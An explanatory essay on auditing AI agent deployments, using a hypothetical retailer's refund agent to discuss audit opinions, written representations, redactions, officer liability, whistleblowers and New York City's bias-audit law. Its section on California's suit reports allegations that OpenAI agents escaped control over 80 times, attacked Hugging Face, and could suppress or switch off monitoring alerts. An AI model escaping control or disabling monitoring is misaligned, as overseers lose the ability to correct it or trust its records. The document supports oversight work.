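The retailer will ask instead for a favorable opinion "except for 60 refunds". The auditor should refuse, because nobody has shown that the problem is limited to those refunds. Without the rule in the letter, the retailer could also argue that missing records are only a gap in the evidence, and press the auditor to give no opinion.

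In the third version, the retailer refuses to provide the processor's data or to let the auditor contact the processor. The auditor has a tidy log of 12,000 refunds and no idea that 60 are missing:

> We do not express an opinion on the retailer's claim. The retailer did not allow us to obtain payment records from its processor, so we could not determine whether its log includes every refund above $500.

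AS 3105 bars the auditor from adding that all 12,000 logged refunds had approvals, because a list of completed procedures, or a favourable opinion on part of the subject, tends to overshadow the disclaimer. The retailer would surely quote the sentence about approvals and leave out the rest.

The third report sounds much milder than the second, though the underlying facts are the same. A retailer that knows about the 60 therefore does better by refusing access. The insurer can remove that advantage by stating in its policy that a disclaimer caused by the retailer's refusal has the same consequences as an adverse conclusion.

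### What a company attestation is worth

Before signing the audit report, a financial auditor gets a letter from the company's managers confirming what they have told the auditor. Accountants call these statements written representations, and the main standards for them are the PCAOB's AS 2805 and the IAASB's ISA 580. The PCAOB's model letter has signature lines for the chief executive and the chief financial officer.

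Both standards treat the statements as necessary evidence that cannot replace other tests. According to the PCAOB, the statements complement other procedures, confirm what managers have said or implied, and reduce misunderstandings. They are most useful for facts that exist mainly in people's heads. For example, the model letter has the signers state that they know of no fraud allegations from employees, former employees or others, which a log query could not establish.

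For the refund audit, the letter might include these statements:

- The retailer has given the auditor every record of refunds above $500.
- It has disclosed every occasion it knows of when the approval screen failed.
- It has disclosed every design weakness it knows of, including those that would cost more to fix than the repair is worth.
- It knows of no complaint, from staff or anyone else, about unapproved refunds.

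The middle two adapt statements that the PCAOB requires from outside service firms. The first of these has no exemption for small omissions. The PCAOB's *AI 28 ARM Amendment* (2017) notes that managers in a financial audit must state that they have made all financial records available, with no materiality limit. If 60 refunds are missing, the retailer can't defend the statement by saying they are only 0.5% of the total.

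Managers sign "to the best of our knowledge and belief", but a chief executive may never have opened the log, so the engineer who runs it should sign too.

An attestation cannot replace a test the auditor could have done. If the processor's list is available, a signed statement that the log is complete adds almost nothing, and if the list contradicts the statement, the auditor has to doubt the retailer's other statements too. An auditor may have to rely on an attestation when the evidence no longer exists. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had to accept OpenAI's attestation about the days before July 6 because OpenAI had already erased the agents' messages. An auditor in that position should report which part of the conclusion depends only on the company's attestation.

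### Reporting refusals and redactions

Under the PCAOB's *AS 2805 ARM Amendment* (2017), an auditor cannot give a clean opinion if managers refuse to provide written representations. The auditor ordinarily disclaims an opinion or withdraws, although a qualified opinion may be enough, depending on what the managers refused to provide and why. The auditor also has to consider whether to keep trusting the managers' other statements.

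Some refusals to sign are reasonable. The retailer's lawyer may object to "no employee has ever shared a login", which nobody could know. The auditor can offer "we know of no shared logins" instead, and refusing to sign that version would be much more worrying. The report should quote the statement the auditor asked for, say who declined and what reason they gave, and explain how this changed the conclusion. Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI allows roughly this kind of reporting.

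The auditor should mark each redaction where it occurs. A marker such as "the retailer asked us to remove a description of its fraud checks; this does not affect our conclusion" reveals none of the retailer's secrets. If the retailer wants to remove the cause of the 60 missing refunds, a marker is not enough, because a reader who knew the cause might judge the other 12,000 refunds differently. The auditor should then either refuse to publish the shortened version or modify the conclusion.

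### Dates, assumptions and changes

The report needs to state the period it covers, the date the auditor finished testing and the date of signature. AS 2601, the PCAOB's standard on outside service firms, distinguishes two kinds of events between the end of the period and the signature. Some reveal conditions that already existed during the period. If an engineer admits in January that the approval screen had accepted expired passwords since August, the auditor has to reopen the tests. Others are new conditions, such as a model that the retailer installed in January. These don't change the conclusion about last year, but the report should disclose them if readers might otherwise be misled. The auditor has no duty to detect such events but should ask managers about them and get their answer in writing.

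The report should also list the assumptions the auditor could not test. In the refund audit, one is that the person signed in as Dana Cole really was Dana Cole.

A correct conclusion about last year's refunds stays correct, but later changes can remove the insurer's reason to expect the same next year. The report should therefore identify the changes that would do this, such as a new model, a different limit, a rebuilt approval screen, another payment route or wider permission to edit the log. AS 2601 suggests that a report on how well controls worked should ordinarily cover at least six months to be useful. If a developer replaces its model every 110 days, any six-month period includes at least two models, so the auditor should report the results for each one separately.

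If the auditor learns after publication that the conclusion was wrong when signed, the insurer must be told. Under PCAOB rules on such discoveries, the auditor presses the company to inform the people relying on the report and, if the company won't, notifies them directly where practicable.

According to Mondaq, California's AB 1405 will require covered reports to include supporting documentation, measures to fix any deficiencies, and a signed and dated compliance statement.

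### Company officers

The obvious model for holding officers responsible is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after Enron's collapse. The chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company must certify in each quarterly and annual report that they know of no material falsehood in it, have evaluated the company's internal controls, and have told the auditors about significant weaknesses and any fraud involving managers. An officer who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to 10 years in prison, or up to 20 if the act was wilful. Anyone who destroys, alters or falsifies records to obstruct a federal investigation also faces up to 20 years, even if the investigation has not started.

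For AI agents, the certification would cover the logs. Its main benefit would come before any prosecution, because an officer who has to sign that the logging controls work will ask the engineers whether they do. The rule against destroying records would help less, because the offence requires intent. If a refund agent deleted its own log while tidying a folder, probably nobody would have had that intent.

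Current AI laws mostly punish companies rather than individuals. California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and bars large frontier developers from making such statements about their compliance with their own safety frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The EU's AI Act is closer to a rule about audits, because it allows fines of up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information to notified bodies or authorities that requested it.

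Neither law would apply to the retailer's refund claim. If the retailer knowingly gave the insurer a false claim about approvals, the insurer could probably cancel the policy or refuse to pay, and general laws on fraud and deceptive business practices might also apply.

Florida is trying to hold an individual responsible under such general laws. In a lawsuit filed in June 2026, the state alleges that OpenAI concealed ChatGPT's risks and suppressed internal safety warnings, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. In its complaint, the state seeks to make OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable.

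### California's suit against OpenAI

California also turned to general laws when it sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, a harm to the community at large. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack on Hugging Face only days later, from Hugging Face.

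Much of the case depends on incidents that OpenAI itself recorded. The state alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint contrasts this with the 27 incidents OpenAI had disclosed publicly, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) notes that the complaint also cites OpenAI's October report that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off.

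The gap between 80 and 27 is like the one between the processor's list and the retailer's log, though it is harder to interpret. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that OpenAI reported the 80 itself and that they are not separately confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been minor. Outsiders can't tell because, the state alleges, OpenAI refused to provide details of all the incidents it knew about. It allegedly answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications about selected incidents. If so, an attorney general with legal powers to demand documents got less than the Hugging Face investigators got by agreement.

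OpenAI told NPR, the US public radio network, that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. It also said it has engaged constructively with the attorney general (NPR report republished by KPBS, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

The state wants restitution, any profits from the alleged practices, court orders to stop those practices, and $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total only $400,000, but they could be much higher if it counted each person misled. The court orders probably matter more, since they could require the monitoring and disclosure that OpenAI has so far chosen for itself.

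### The company that uses the agent

A deployer generally can't avoid responsibility by blaming its agent. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer relied on the airline's chatbot, which wrongly said that a reduced bereavement fare could be claimed after travel. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian small-claims tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, but they seem unlikely to accept the airline's argument.

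California has had a similar law, AB 316, since January 2026. A defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in its defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. It can still argue that it took reasonable care or that someone else was at fault. So if the refund agent wrongly refuses a customer, the retailer has to answer for the refusal and can then try to recover the cost from the developer under their contract.

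Even after the retailer accepts responsibility, records help it show whether the developer's model, the retailer's own settings or an employee caused the error. They also protect Dana Cole from blame for a payment she never saw.

### Auditors

The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year and other firms that audit listed companies at least every three years. It can fine a firm or revoke its registration. In 2023, Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 over its Wirecard audits and barred it for two years from taking on new audit clients that are listed companies or other public-interest entities, which was a much heavier punishment than the fine for a firm of EY's size.

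AB 1405 will give California a lighter version. Mondaq reports that the state agency may investigate alleged violations, and that a confirmed violation is grounds for removing the auditor from the registry and referring the case to the attorney general. For accountants, the state's accountancy board coordinates enforcement. But someone first has to allege a violation, and AB 1405 guarantees the report only to the audited company, which is unlikely to complain about an auditor who missed 60 refunds in its favour. Routine inspections would help, because an inspector could ask whether the auditor had requested the processor's list.

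Readers can also sue, though US states differ on who may do so. In California, since the state supreme court's 1992 decision in *Bily v. Arthur Young*, outsiders generally can't sue an auditor for ordinary negligence. They can sue for a negligent misstatement if the auditor meant the report to influence them in a particular transaction. So if the refund report is "intended solely for the retailer's management", the insurer may have no claim over a careless conclusion. Before the work starts, the insurer should ask the auditor to name it as an intended reader.

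### Employees who speak to auditors

Suppose a supervisor tells the auditor that the weekend team shares a login, and the retailer dismisses her a month later. She probably has no clear legal protection. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report a suspected breach of the law to a government agency, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. It does not list private outside auditors, and sharing a login may not break any law. SB 53 protects some safety staff at frontier developers, but again only for reports to public authorities or people inside the company. The whistleblower provision of Sarbanes-Oxley mainly concerns fraud at listed companies.

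EU law comes closer. The EU's whistleblower directive lets companies use outsiders to run their internal reporting channels and mentions auditors as an example, and the AI Act extends the directive to breaches of that act. A retailer anywhere could do something similar by designating the auditor as an official recipient of staff concerns, promising in writing not to retaliate, and telling all employees about both before the interviews begin.

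When a company's staff fear dismissal, an auditor learns very little from hearing no complaints. According to NPR, California's accusations against OpenAI include discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

### New York City's experience with published audits

Laws that rely on publication are based on the idea that companies will act differently once outsiders can read the results. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, is a partial test of this idea. Employers that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people must commission a yearly bias audit and post a summary of the results. The law does not require them to stop using a tool that does badly in the audit.

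Few employers posted anything. That September, Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law* found posted results from five companies. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators then checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to job applicants. The 373 employers without a posted audit had not necessarily broken the law, because employers have wide discretion in deciding whether it covers their tools. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer ignored the law, decided its software was exempt or used no such software.

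The city did little to resolve it. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one possible breach. RiskTemplate's compliance guide, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), reports that the Comptroller's staff found 17 at the same companies. The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, and the department agreed to most of them, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Whether enforcement has improved since then is unclear.

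This is good evidence that a duty to publish achieves little when companies decide whether it applies and nobody checks. But so few audits were published that it is almost no evidence about whether they change how companies hire. Outside audits have changed products elsewhere. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini found in *Actionable Auditing* (2019) that three companies publicly named for inaccurate facial analysis cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by 18 to 30 percentage points within months. Those auditors chose the companies themselves, tested products anyone could buy and published the results with names attached. The retailer's auditor would need the retailer's agreement to do any of this.

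City & State (2026) reported in August that the latest state audit in New York criticised the city for relying on its own agencies to report which AI tools they use. The city's technology office replied that its annual report in March had documented a record number of tools. That number is self-reported, like the 12,000 refunds in the retailer's log.
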